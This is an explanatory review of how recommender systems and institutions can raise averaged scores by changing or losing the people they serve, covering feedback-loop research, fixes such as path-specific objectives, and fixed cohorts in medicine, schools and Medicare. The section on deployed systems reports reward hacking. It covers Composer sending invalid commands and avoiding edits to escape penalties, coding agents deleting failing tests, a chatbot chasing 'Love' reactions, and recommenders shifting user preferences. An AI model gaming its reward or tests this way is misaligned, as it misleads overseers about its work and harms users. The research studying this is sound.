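De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a one-time correction may fail because the feedback continues afterwards. They recommend weighing fairness against engagement over a longer period. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) simulates a platform with viewers and content providers. A policy that maximised immediate results reduced the number of providers, while one that considered future participation increased it and performed better overall. Random recommendations retained even more providers but produced less total welfare. However, the researchers gave the far-sighted policy the exact rules by which people would join and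 leave, which no real platform has.

### Losing a group when nobody gains

Saig and Rosenfeld also studied what happens when engineers retrain the model after every change in the mix of user groups. They prove that if each new model is the best possible for the current mix, only a population with one surviving group is stable. Any single model's overall accuracy changes in a straight line as the mix changes. The best available accuracy for each mix is the highest of these lines at that point, so it curves upwards towards the ends, where only one group is left. A mixed population can be in balance, but a small disturbance will push it towards a single group.

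Real models fall short of the best possible, which sometimes allows groups to coexist. With limited data, examples from one group can improve predictions for another. In an image-recognition test, Saig and Rosenfeld used ordinary pictures as one group and mirror images as the other. Accuracy was 93.5% with an even mix and 92.6% with only one group. But in simulation the even mix was unstable, so the population could drift to a state with lower average accuracy. The loop can therefore drive a group away even when there is no incentive to change the population.

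Engineers who know the groups can make such a mix stable by overcorrecting. If they want a 50:50 split and the current split is 60:40, they train the model as if it were 40:60. These results don't account for new users arriving from outside, who could keep a group from disappearing.

Leaving does people less harm if another service suits them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models several services that retrain on their own users while people move towards whichever serves them best. In the model, each group ends up with one service, and the outcome is better than if there were only one service for everyone.

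Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, are less optimistic because they allow for habit and brand loyalty. If people choose a platform out of prior preference at least half the time, a service can fit its own users perfectly and still serve the whole population very badly, even when one model could serve everyone well. The service never receives data from the people who go elsewhere. They suggest that services query their competitors' models and train on the answers. This works if the competitors perform well enough, and it improved weak models in tests that combined real datasets with simulated choices.

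### What platforms have measured

There is much less evidence from real platforms than from proofs and simulations. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service and counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly chose less popular items left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Users who left had also tended to click on items lower in their recommendations, which suggests that the service ranked what they wanted too low. Still, people with unusual tastes may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue.

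The rest of the loop in this study is simulated. In Shashidhar and colleagues' model, if the two groups are hard enough to tell apart, the niche group starts to leave once the majority's share of users passes a threshold. In one artificial example the threshold is 35%, so niche users leave even when the groups are equal in number. In another, both groups use the service more often at first, but the threshold then falls below the majority's share and the niche group leaves. A company that saw use rising in both groups could be reassured too early. When the researchers fitted the model to the music data, the simulation also favoured the majority at the niche users' expense, but the service's records don't show whether this will happen.

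It is also difficult to tell from records alone how far the model caused people to leave. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that populations change both in response to a model and for reasons beyond the company's control. A randomised experiment can help separate these causes.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports such an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and can message them. The usual ranking maximised the expected total number of matches. This objective is a sum rather than an average, but recruiters' attention is limited, so the ranking favoured candidates who were already likely to match. Candidates with few recent matches were much more likely to leave the service.

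For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw a new ranking, and a similar number saw the usual one. The new ranking moved up candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages and had a reasonable chance of a match. Users' odds of leaving were 4.3% lower under the new ranking, with roughly 20,000 users in each comparison group. If the ranking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight, so the result is inconclusive. The researchers found no sign that companies became more likely to leave.

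The design would have made a real effect hard to detect. Slightly more than half of the users appeared in the lists of both sets of recruiters, so the two groups being compared overlapped. A user also counted towards a group only if one of its recruiters saw them during the test, so the new ranking may have brought more people who were already likely to leave into its own group. Ute and colleagues adjusted for 14 characteristics recorded beforehand, which should have removed some of this bias.

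Their experiment tests only one step in the loop, whether extra attention keeps poorly served users. To test the whole loop, a platform would have to randomly assign users to separate models and retrain each model on its own remaining users for many rounds.

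## Learning systems that score better by changing their users

Retraining a system on the users who remain can drive users away as a side effect, but a system could also learn to drive them away because losing them raises its score. Krueger and colleagues studied which kinds of training reveal this incentive.

Suppose a news site has 100 readers, and its recommender's score is the share of their clicks that it predicts correctly. The recommender is right 90% of the time for 50 sports fans and 50% for 50 readers with varied tastes, so its average score is 70%. If 40 of the varied readers leave, the average rises to 83%. If those 40 stay but become sports fans, it rises to 86%. The recommender hasn't become better at predicting either kind of reader in either case.

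Researchers call a change in who uses a service *covariate shift*, and a change in what a given user likes *concept shift*. Measuring a fixed list of people would not prevent concept shift, which leaves the same people on the list and makes them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people find a false news story more believable after seeing it once, which suggests that a recommender can affect what its users will click on later.

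Auto-induced distributional shift covers both kinds of change when the system itself causes them, and it isn't always a fault. A collision alarm that works well changes the data it receives by making crashes rarer, but preventing crashes is its purpose. The news site's designers, however, wanted better predictions for the readers they already had.

### Two small tests of short-sighted learners

The benefit of changing users usually comes later, so a myopic (short-sighted) learner should have no reason to change them. Krueger and colleagues checked this with two tests simple enough that any learner able to discover the delayed benefit would probably act on it.

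In the guessing test, a program guesses two random numbers in every round, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance σ². Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. The program's error is the squared distance between guess and number, so guessing p instead of zero for the first number raises its expected error from 1 to 1 + p². A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from it in the next round. A program that guesses this way fails the test, because it has changed its task instead of getting better at it.

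The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here an agent plays against its own previous move and receives the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a round, and one that always defects earns −½. The designers want a short-sighted agent, which should defect, so an agent fails if it mostly cooperates. "Cooperation" here stands for giving up something now to change the conditions the agent will face later.

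Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. Many learners now failed, even though they were scored the same way. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

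Copying can favour foresight because it compares learners after several rounds, by which time an earlier sacrifice has led to higher rewards. But learners failed even when copying happened after every round, because the latest reward depends on an agent's earlier moves and agents tend to repeat their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to defecting earns ½ once and −½ from then on. Unless it has only just switched, its latest reward is lower than a steady cooperator's, so the procedure replaces it with a copy of a cooperator.

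Krueger and colleagues tested these two explanations separately. When they replaced the copying with a procedure that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. They also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer procedure. Under particular starting conditions, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. These agents seldom changed their move, so their estimates of cooperation's value came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation. An engineer who sets a learner to consider only immediate rewards therefore can't be sure that it will behave that way.

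### A simulated news site

The larger experiment was a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader visited, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the reader clicked on something. The loyalty of that reader's type, which determined how often readers of that type visited, then changed in proportion to their interest in the top article. Showing them any type of article in the top position also raised their interest in that type relative to the others.

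Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials. The copies started with the same readers, with all reader types about equally common. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In the runs with population-based training, the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate every ten steps.

The mix of readers usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training sped this up, made accuracy rise faster, and made readers' interests change faster and further.

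Faster learning might explain all of this, since a recommender that chooses better articles builds loyalty sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the runs with population-based training changed both the mix of readers and their interests more, but at low accuracy they changed them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This seems plausible, but accuracy rises partly because the readers change. Two runs may reach the same accuracy in different ways and after different numbers of steps, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the incentive from faster learning.

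The simulation also has the shifts built in, as Krueger and colleagues emphasise. A type of reader that visits more often has more chances to become loyal, and so visits more often still. The collapse to one type is therefore not evidence that a real news site would lose its other readers. The experiment tests whether a change in the training procedure can speed up or enlarge a shift that is already possible. The results held under other settings as long as the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

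### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. With swapping, an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next. Cooperators no longer score better than their rivals, so training stops favouring them.

In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, and no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

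Swapping failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed, and without that training, it mostly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one copy's readers may be wrong for another's.

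Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to the copies it has already influenced. When they ran the simulation, swapping slowed learning at first, and readers' interests changed less than without it. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and interests changed more.

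Context swapping assumes that events in one copy don't affect the others, but a real platform would have to create the copies by dividing up its users, who may talk to one another.

### Ignoring gains that come through the users

Farquhar and colleagues propose to change what the learner gets credit for. A recommendation can increase clicks directly, because the reader likes the article, or indirectly, by changing the reader's interests so that later clicks are more likely. They draw these effects as arrows in a diagram. A system has an incentive to control readers' interests only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through those interests to its reward.

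A *path-specific objective* removes the links between the system's actions and whatever the designers want to protect. It calculates the reward an action would bring if readers' interests had developed as they would under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations. The system still gets credit for choosing articles readers like, but none for changing what they like.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short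 way. Likewise, a recommender with this objective could still benefit from changes in its users that it didn't seek.

They tested the method on Krueger's news simulation, using 100 random starting points and three ways of calculating how readers' interests would have developed by default. All three reduced the change in interests, had little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

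The mix of readers changed as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues had deliberately left loyalty unprotected because they considered it acceptable for a site to build loyalty by serving people well. Their experiment therefore supports using the method against concept shift but doesn't test whether it works against covariate shift.

In principle, designers could protect the user mix in the same way. When 40 of the varied readers left the news site in the first example, the ordinary average rose from 70% to 83%. An average that kept the original 50:50 weights would stay at 70%, so the recommender would gain nothing from their departure. But if all the varied readers stopped visiting, the site would have no new clicks for estimating how well it would serve them.

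Removing a system's incentive to change its users also doesn't guarantee that it won't change them. In the simulation, even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, because readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the protected thing is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They admit this is hard to prove. Designers must also know enough about cause and effect to calculate what would have happened by default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide this knowledge, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

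### Penalising changes in what users like

A recommender can change people's preferences even when it has no incentive to, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalises the change itself. Penalising every change would be too strict, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. The paper therefore defines "safe" ways for preferences to develop and discourages the recommender from moving users far from them. One is for users to keep their starting preferences. Another is for their preferences to develop as they would under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

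The method calculates how much engagement the chosen items would have produced if users had kept their starting preferences, and how much if users had the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. It adds both figures to the ordinary engagement score. A recommender that changes users' tastes and then satisfies the new ones scores well on ordinary engagement but badly on the other two measures.

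| Total engagement in the simulation | With users' actual preferences | With starting preferences | With preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted recommender | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term recommender | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term recommender with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by shifting nearly everyone's tastes to one region, where users chose more predictably. Its recommendations had no value when judged by users' starting preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

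Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%. The improvement in the other two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the system was trained to raise exactly those numbers. The results do show that a recommender can avoid the worst shifts and still keep people engaged.

A platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. A recommender trained against this model did almost as well as one trained with full knowledge of how preferences changed. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate them.

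The simulated users also never left. If they could, this penalty might not protect them, because users who leave no longer count toward engagement or the penalty. A recommender could then improve its average by losing the users who would be hardest to please unless it changed them.

### What happens on real platforms

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a deployed system learned to drive away users because they lowered its score. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. Platforms have the records needed to look for either effect, but outsiders usually don't.

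The kind of training that could reveal such an incentive is now in use. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully deployed video recommender that learns from users' behaviour through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. De Pasquale and colleagues consider recommenders that use this method still largely experimental. In an online test of OneRec-V2, the training raised watch time by 0.61%, but we can't tell from that figure whether the same people watched more or the mix of people changed.

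Online tests can mislead for this reason. Companies usually judge a new algorithm by showing it to a random group of users for a short time, before many of them have left. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service with two visible segments of users. Equal numbers of newcomers join each segment in every period, and people who get better recommendations stay longer. Under the old algorithm, recommendation quality (the share of suggested films that people watch, for example) is 75% in one segment and 25% in the other. A new algorithm changes these figures to about 70% and 44%. The results below follow from Ma's equations.

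| | Old algorithm | New algorithm during the test | New algorithm in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Users who leave each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

During the test, three quarters of the users still belong to the well-served segment, as they did under the old algorithm. Later, people in the other segment stay longer and come to make up about a third of the users, while the well-served segment slowly shrinks. This change in the mix accounts for the entire fall in average quality from 63.7% to 61.1%. The number of users ends up about 3.5% lower than under the old algorithm.

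Ma proves that in this model average quality and the number of users always rise and fall together in the long run. Making the service worse for one segment, without improving it for the other, would therefore lower the average. Those people would leave sooner, but new ones like them would keep arriving at the same rate. A service has more to gain from driving people away if doing so also stops others like them from joining. Ma's results are mathematical and use no data from Yelp, where he works, or any other platform.

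Even a perfectly randomised test can compare the wrong people. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that a new feature can affect who answers a satisfaction survey. If it annoys some users so much that they ignore the survey, average satisfaction among those who answer may rise. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) shows that short tests also give too little weight to people who visit rarely, because many of them don't appear during the test. A company that relied on such figures could unintentionally choose an algorithm that suits its most committed users and worsens the service for everybody else.

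Language models that learn from their users raise the same concern, because people who have left give no more feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love" reactions. In the version optimized most aggressively for these reactions, the share of responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because affectionate farewells had often received "Love" reactions. This is evidence that the model exploited its score by pleasing the users who react, but not that it changed who used it.

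### Leaving out the cases that would fail

The closest example from a deployed system involves tasks instead of people. Composer is a model that writes and edits code for customers of the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor trains the model on customers' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Composer has to send commands to other programs, such as one that reads files. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by sending invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

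The Texas schools that exempted weak pupils from tests raised their pass rates in the same way. Cursor solved this by counting broken commands as failures, which puts the discarded tasks back into the average.

Composer later found another way to avoid penalties. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it began asking customers clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is more likely to be caught with real customers, because they complain. That is probably true of customers who stay. In one test of the training, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but that measure misses customers who give up and leave, and the published results don't include departures.

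Coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, can raise a program's pass rate to 100% by deleting every test it fails, which leaves the program just as faulty. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) cites a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the fault. The benchmark measures how often models exploit tests by giving them tests that contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents programming problems in an environment where they can easily edit the test files or write code that works only for the listed tests. It found that another language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that additional hidden tests helped only a little. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), recent evidence suggests that models are cheating on tests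 more often.

Evidence from ordinary programming work is more reassuring. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 sets of changes that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Comparing changes within the same project and adjusting for their size, they found that the odds of deleting tests were 23% to 49% lower when a coding agent had taken part than when there was no sign of one, and the odds of adding tests were at least 50% higher.

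These figures cover only changes the projects accepted, so they leave out deletions that a reviewer noticed and rejected. They also don't distinguish tests deleted to hide a fault from tests that were no longer needed. Still, if agents often removed failing tests and reviewers often missed it, the odds of deletion should have been higher with agents, but they were lower.

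## Counting everyone who started: fixed cohorts and intention to treat

Cursor put its model's discarded tasks back into the average, and public services can likewise count people who leave. They can do this with a *fixed cohort*, a group listed on a set date whose members all stay in the denominator whatever happens to them later.

An averaged objective normally depends on M(a), the list of members that results from the optimiser's action a. If the list closes before the optimiser acts, it becomes a constant list, M₀, with n₀ members:

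A(a) = (total of uᵢ(a) over everyone on M₀) / n₀

The action can now affect the average only through the outcomes of the people on the list.

Suppose a pain clinic lists ten patients in January and scores their health out of 10 in December. If all ten stayed, seven would score 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6, and the other three would score 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 5.5. If those three leave in the autumn, the remaining seven average 7, whatever happens to the three who left. An average over everyone on the January list still depends on the health of those three.

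| After the three leave | Average of the seven who remain | Average of the ten who started |
|---|---|---|
| They find better care and score 5 each | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Their scores stay the same | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| They get worse and score 1 each | 7.0 | 5.2 |

A clinic graded on all ten gains nothing by driving these patients out, but it does gain by referring them somewhere that can help them more, as most people would want.

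Medical trials use the same principle under the name *intention to treat*. Researchers compare patients by the group they were first assigned to, whether or not they received or finished the treatment. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to surgery and 100 to a drug. Ten of the surgery patients die while waiting for the operation and five die after it, while fifteen of the drug patients die. By intention to treat, 15% die in each group. If the researchers count only the 90 surgery patients who had the operation, surgery has a death rate of 5.6% and looks far better than the drug.

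The drawback is that intention to treat measures the effect of offering a treatment, not of receiving it. If half the patients assigned to an effective drug never take it, the trial will show only about half the benefit the drug gives to people who take it.

### What to do about people who leave

If the three patients stay in the denominator, they still need a score. The best option is for the clinic to trace them and measure their health, but this costs money, and people who left because they were ill or angry may be the hardest to reach.

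The clinic could instead estimate the missing scores, which statisticians call imputation. If it gives each leaver the average score of the patients who stayed, the overall average is 7, the same as if it had left them out. Estimates based on remaining patients who had similar scores in the summer would be better, but they assume that leaving isn't a sign of getting worse. Using each leaver's last score is simpler, but it would let the clinic raise its average by discharging people on a good day, much as American training agencies chose when to record that trainees had left.

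Another option is to assign a fixed score to every patient who leaves. If that score is zero, the ten patients average 4.9 after the three leave, and if it is 4, they average 6.1. The clinic gains by losing anyone who would otherwise score below the fixed score, so a score of 4 brings back the incentive to drive out all three. A score of zero removes that incentive, but it counts a patient who moves to another city as a complete failure and gives the clinic a reason to keep someone who would score 5 if she stayed and 8 somewhere else.

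### Outcomes that do not exist for people who have died

Some outcomes would be missing even with unlimited follow-up. A study of quality of life a year after treatment has no score for people who have died, because they have no quality of life to measure. Statisticians call this *truncation by death*. It differs from ordinary missing data, where researchers didn't collect a value that exists.

Suppose that without treatment, 60 of 100 patients would survive the year, with an average quality of life of 70 out of 100. With treatment, those 60 would average 72, and another 20 frail patients would survive with scores of 40. The treatment would lower the average among survivors from 70 to 64, although it would make nobody worse off.

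The *survivor average causal effect* is the average effect on people who would survive with or without the treatment. In this example it is 2 points. These people are hard to identify because researchers see each patient only with the treatment or only without it. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, 60 would survive without the treatment and 80 with it. If researchers assume that the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, they can infer that 60 of the 80 treated survivors would have survived anyway, but not which 60. If those 60 all score 72, the effect is a gain of 2 points. If they include the 20 treated survivors with the lowest scores, it is a loss of 8.7. Narrowing this range takes further assumptions, for example about which patients were frail at the start.

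The survivor average causal effect does not count the 20 lives saved, so a service judged on it would also need to publish its death rate. Researchers could instead score each death as zero and average over all 100 patients. The treatment then raises the average from 42 to 51.2, but someone has to justify treating death as equivalent to the lowest possible quality of life.

Costs create the opposite problem. A dead patient needs no further care, so the average cost of a fixed cohort can fall when its members die early. An insurer measured on a fixed cohort can't gain by losing a patient to another insurer, but it can still gain if the patient dies.

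### Fertility treatment that stops early

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several stages at which a patient can be left out of the figures. A woman usually takes drugs to ripen her eggs, a doctor retrieves them, a laboratory fertilises them, and the doctor transfers one or more embryos to her womb. RRM Academy summarises national figures for 2019 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that publishes clinics' success rates. Clinics started 209,687 cycles intending to transfer an embryo. These led to 171,206 transfers and 77,998 deliveries of a live baby, a success rate of 45.6% per transfer but 37.2% per cycle started.

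A clinic can raise its success rate per transfer by cancelling cycles that look unpromising, or by transferring several embryos at once. Suppose a woman has two embryos, each with a 40% chance of becoming a baby. If the doctor transfers them one at a time, using the second only if the first fails, she has a 64% chance of giving birth, but the success rate per transfer is 40%. Transferring both at once gives her the same 64% chance and raises the rate per transfer to 64%. It also gives her a 16% chance of twins, which would make the pregnancy riskier for her and the babies. If the clinic counts births per egg retrieval, both approaches have a 64% success rate.

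In 2016 the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, to which many American clinics belong, recognised that clinics were skipping the immediate embryo transfer after retrieving eggs, according to MDedge's *Understanding clinic-reported IVF success rates*. The society moved to a cumulative rate, which starts from cycles intended to retrieve eggs and counts births from any transfer within a year of the retrieval. The Hospitalist says that the society wanted to reduce the pressure to transfer several embryos, and that the change encouraged transfers of one at a time. The risks of twin pregnancies also gave clinics a reason to transfer one embryo, so the new rate may not be the only cause.

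For women using their own eggs, CDC now publishes births per intended retrieval, per actual retrieval and per transfer. CDC's *How to Interpret ART Success Rates* says clinics may still keep people with a low chance of success out of the count of intended retrievals, either by discouraging them from starting treatment or by encouraging them to use donor eggs, for which CDC publishes success only per transfer. CDC doesn't collect information about how clinics select patients, so its figures can't show how often this happens.

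### Graduation rates and school league tables

American states used to have considerable freedom in choosing whom to count in their high school graduation rates. In a press release for its report *Getting Honest About Grad Rates*, the advocacy group Education Trust criticised several of their methods. North Carolina reported a rate of 97%, but this was the share of *graduates* who had taken four years or less, so it left out everyone who dropped out. New Mexico reported almost 90% by counting only pupils who reached the final year. Washington's rate fell from 79% to 66% when the state included dropouts from every grade instead of only the last.

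Following pupils from the start of high school gives a very different picture. North Carolina's four-year rate on this basis was 68.1% in 2006, according to N.C. Center for Public Policy Research's *Missing Person* (2017). In 2008 the federal government told all states to report such a rate from the 2010–11 school year:

graduation rate = members of the cohort who earn a regular diploma within four years / (pupils who entered ninth grade four years ago + transfers in − transfers out, emigrants and deaths)

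A school needs written proof before it can count a pupil as a transfer, and a pupil who disappears without a record stays in the denominator of the graduation rate (All4Ed, 2013). Pupils join the cohort when they first enter ninth grade, according to *Detailed Methodology for Calculation of Four-Year On-Time Graduation Rates* from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. A school can therefore no longer postpone counting weak pupils by making them repeat that year, as some Texas schools may have done with test scores.

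The permitted subtractions still give schools some room to select pupils. If 66 of 100 ninth-graders graduate on time, the rate is 66%. If the school persuades ten of the other 34 to register for home schooling, the rate rises to 66 out of 90, or 73%. Education Week (2017) reports that moving weak pupils to home schooling can inflate graduation rates in this way, and that some alternative schools had used a code for adult education to remove pupils who were likely to fail.

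FFT Education Datalab has proposed replacing England's January count of exam-year pupils with a measure that weights pupils by how long they spent at each school. Secondary education up to GCSEs lasts 15 terms. A pupil who leaves just before the January count has spent 13 of those terms at the school, so the school would carry 13/15 of the responsibility for the pupil's results instead of none. A school that accepted the pupil for the last two terms would carry only 2/15, so it would have less reason to refuse.

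FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2018, part two* (2018) tested the proposal on 62 academy trusts, organisations that run groups of state schools. It used Progress 8, which compares pupils' results across eight subjects with those of pupils who had similar marks at the end of primary school. A score of 0.5 means pupils did about half a grade better in each subject. Reweighting lowered the scores of 44 trusts, raised those of 15 and left three unchanged, with an average change of −0.04.

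The scores depended on how the researchers treated leavers. They first gave pupils with no recorded exam results a score of zero, which lowered Northern Schools Trust's score from −0.30 to −0.53, the largest fall. When they left out these pupils, and others whose results hadn't counted for any school, the trust's score was −0.42. Some pupils without results had emigrated, so the fairest figure probably lies between the two. FFT Education Datalab recommends letting schools apply to remove pupils who have died or left England permanently.

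Using results from 2023/24, FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) found that reweighting would change the scores of 77% of schools by no more than 0.1 and lower the scores of only six schools by 0.5 or more. The size of a fall also depends on when pupils left, how well they later did and who replaced them, so a large fall doesn't prove off-rolling. The reform can still be worthwhile even if most schools' scores change little, because a school near the bottom of the table can have a strong reason to lose a particular pupil.

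### The dispute over accountable care organisations

A group can look fixed at one level while its members change at another, which complicates the evidence on Medicare's accountable care organisations. These are groups of doctors, sometimes with hospitals, that take responsibility for the cost and quality of their Medicare patients' care. In the early years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program, if they spent less than a benchmark based on their own past spending, nearly all could earn up to half the difference. They could reduce their spending by providing care more efficiently or by losing expensive patients.

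Early evaluations, some of them by J. Michael McWilliams and his colleagues, found that the organisations had reduced spending by an average of about 1.1% by the end of 2014. The evaluations used a form of intention to treat, keeping the same medical practices in the group even if a practice, or its whole organisation, later left the programme. *Exit Rates of Accountable Care Organizations That Serve High Proportions of Beneficiaries* reports that 168 organisations, 29% of those it studied, left between 2012 and 2018.

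Markovitz, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2019) argued that the savings might come from selection. In a 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare from 2008 to 2014, their first comparison suggested that the programme cut spending by $118 per patient each quarter. The estimated savings disappeared when they used the share of nearby clinicians who had joined the programme as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a patient is in the programme but should have no other connection with the patient's spending. If it meets that condition, it separates the programme's effect from decisions about which patients or doctors to keep.

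| | Change in spending per patient |
|---|---|
| Markovitz and colleagues' first comparison | −5.0% |
| The same data, with each organisation's practices held constant | −2.8% |
| Instrumental variable | +0.2% |
| Earlier evaluations | −1.1% |

Two other findings suggested selection. Clinicians whose patients were among the most expensive had a 30.4% chance of leaving the programme, compared with 13.8% for those whose patients had mid-range costs. The first comparison also showed fewer hip fractures among the programme's patients. Better-organised care could hardly have prevented many fractures so quickly, so these patients were probably healthier to begin with. The difference in fractures disappeared when Markovitz and colleagues used the instrumental variable.

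McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues, in *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, replied that the first comparison was the wrong starting point because it didn't allow for lasting differences in spending between medical practices. Practices whose patients had always cost less could appear to be saving money. Correcting this would shrink the estimated savings even if nobody had selected patients. When they held practices constant, the savings were $66 a quarter, or 2.8%. Adding controls for individual patients or clinicians could raise or lower that figure, but never to below the 1.1% in the earlier evaluations.

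McWilliams and colleagues also doubted the instrumental variable. It depends on where a patient's doctor works, so an organisation can change it by steering the patient to another doctor. For organisations that joined in 2013 and 2014, estimates using the variable implied that the programme had *increased* spending by $588 to $1,276 per patient a year, which the researchers found implausible. These estimates also gave most weight to large hospital systems, which had saved little in earlier studies, so they may have measured the programme's effect on a less successful group.

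The margin of error runs from a saving of $51 a quarter to an increase of $62, which further weakens the case for selection. A saving of 1.1% would be about $26, well within that range, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier evaluations even if the instrumental variable is sound.

The figures on departures don't show what would have happened without the programme. People in poor health see more doctors, so Medicare's rules reassign them between medical groups more often. McWilliams and colleagues found a similar pattern in large groups outside the programme. They point out that Medicare recalculates an organisation's benchmark when a practice leaves, which removes most of the gain from dropping an expensive one. An organisation can still benefit if a practice sends expensive patients elsewhere, or if their doctors bill through a practice outside the programme.

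McWilliams and colleagues have the better argument about the years up to 2014, though they were defending their own earlier results. Their method fixes the list of practices but not the list of patients, whom Medicare reassigns every year according to which doctors they see. A practice could therefore have reduced its measured spending by losing expensive patients. McWilliams and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded health risks of patients at doctor-run practices had risen slightly relative to those of other patients nearby. They found no relative change in the share of patients with a history of hip fracture. If selection explains the savings, it must have worked mainly through differences that the records don't show. In *Savings or Selection* (2020), McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues again found modest savings and no sign that organisations had selected healthier patients.

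In Michigan Medicine's *Accountable care organizations study evaluates key Medicare cost quality program*, Markovitz suggests that Medicare introduce future programmes at random or in stages. With random assignment, researchers could keep every practice in its original group, including those that declined to take part. They could do the same with patients listed before the programme began.

### Selection before the list closes

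A fixed cohort can strengthen the incentive to refuse people at the start. If the pain clinic knows it can't remove patients from its figures after January, it has more reason to turn away the three difficult ones in December. To prevent this, the list has to close before the clinic can influence who is on it, which is hard to arrange when the clinic decides whom to admit.

Selection of this kind followed later changes to Medicare's programme, which began to compare organisations more with other providers in their region. Those that already spent less than their neighbours could then expect bonuses without changing anything. Brookings' *Understanding the latest ACO savings* reports that low-spending providers tended to join or stay, while high-spending ones tended to leave. Medicare therefore pays more in bonuses than it can recover in penalties, and loses the chance to save money where spending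 is highest. Keeping every participant in the denominator would account for organisations that leave, but not for those that never join.

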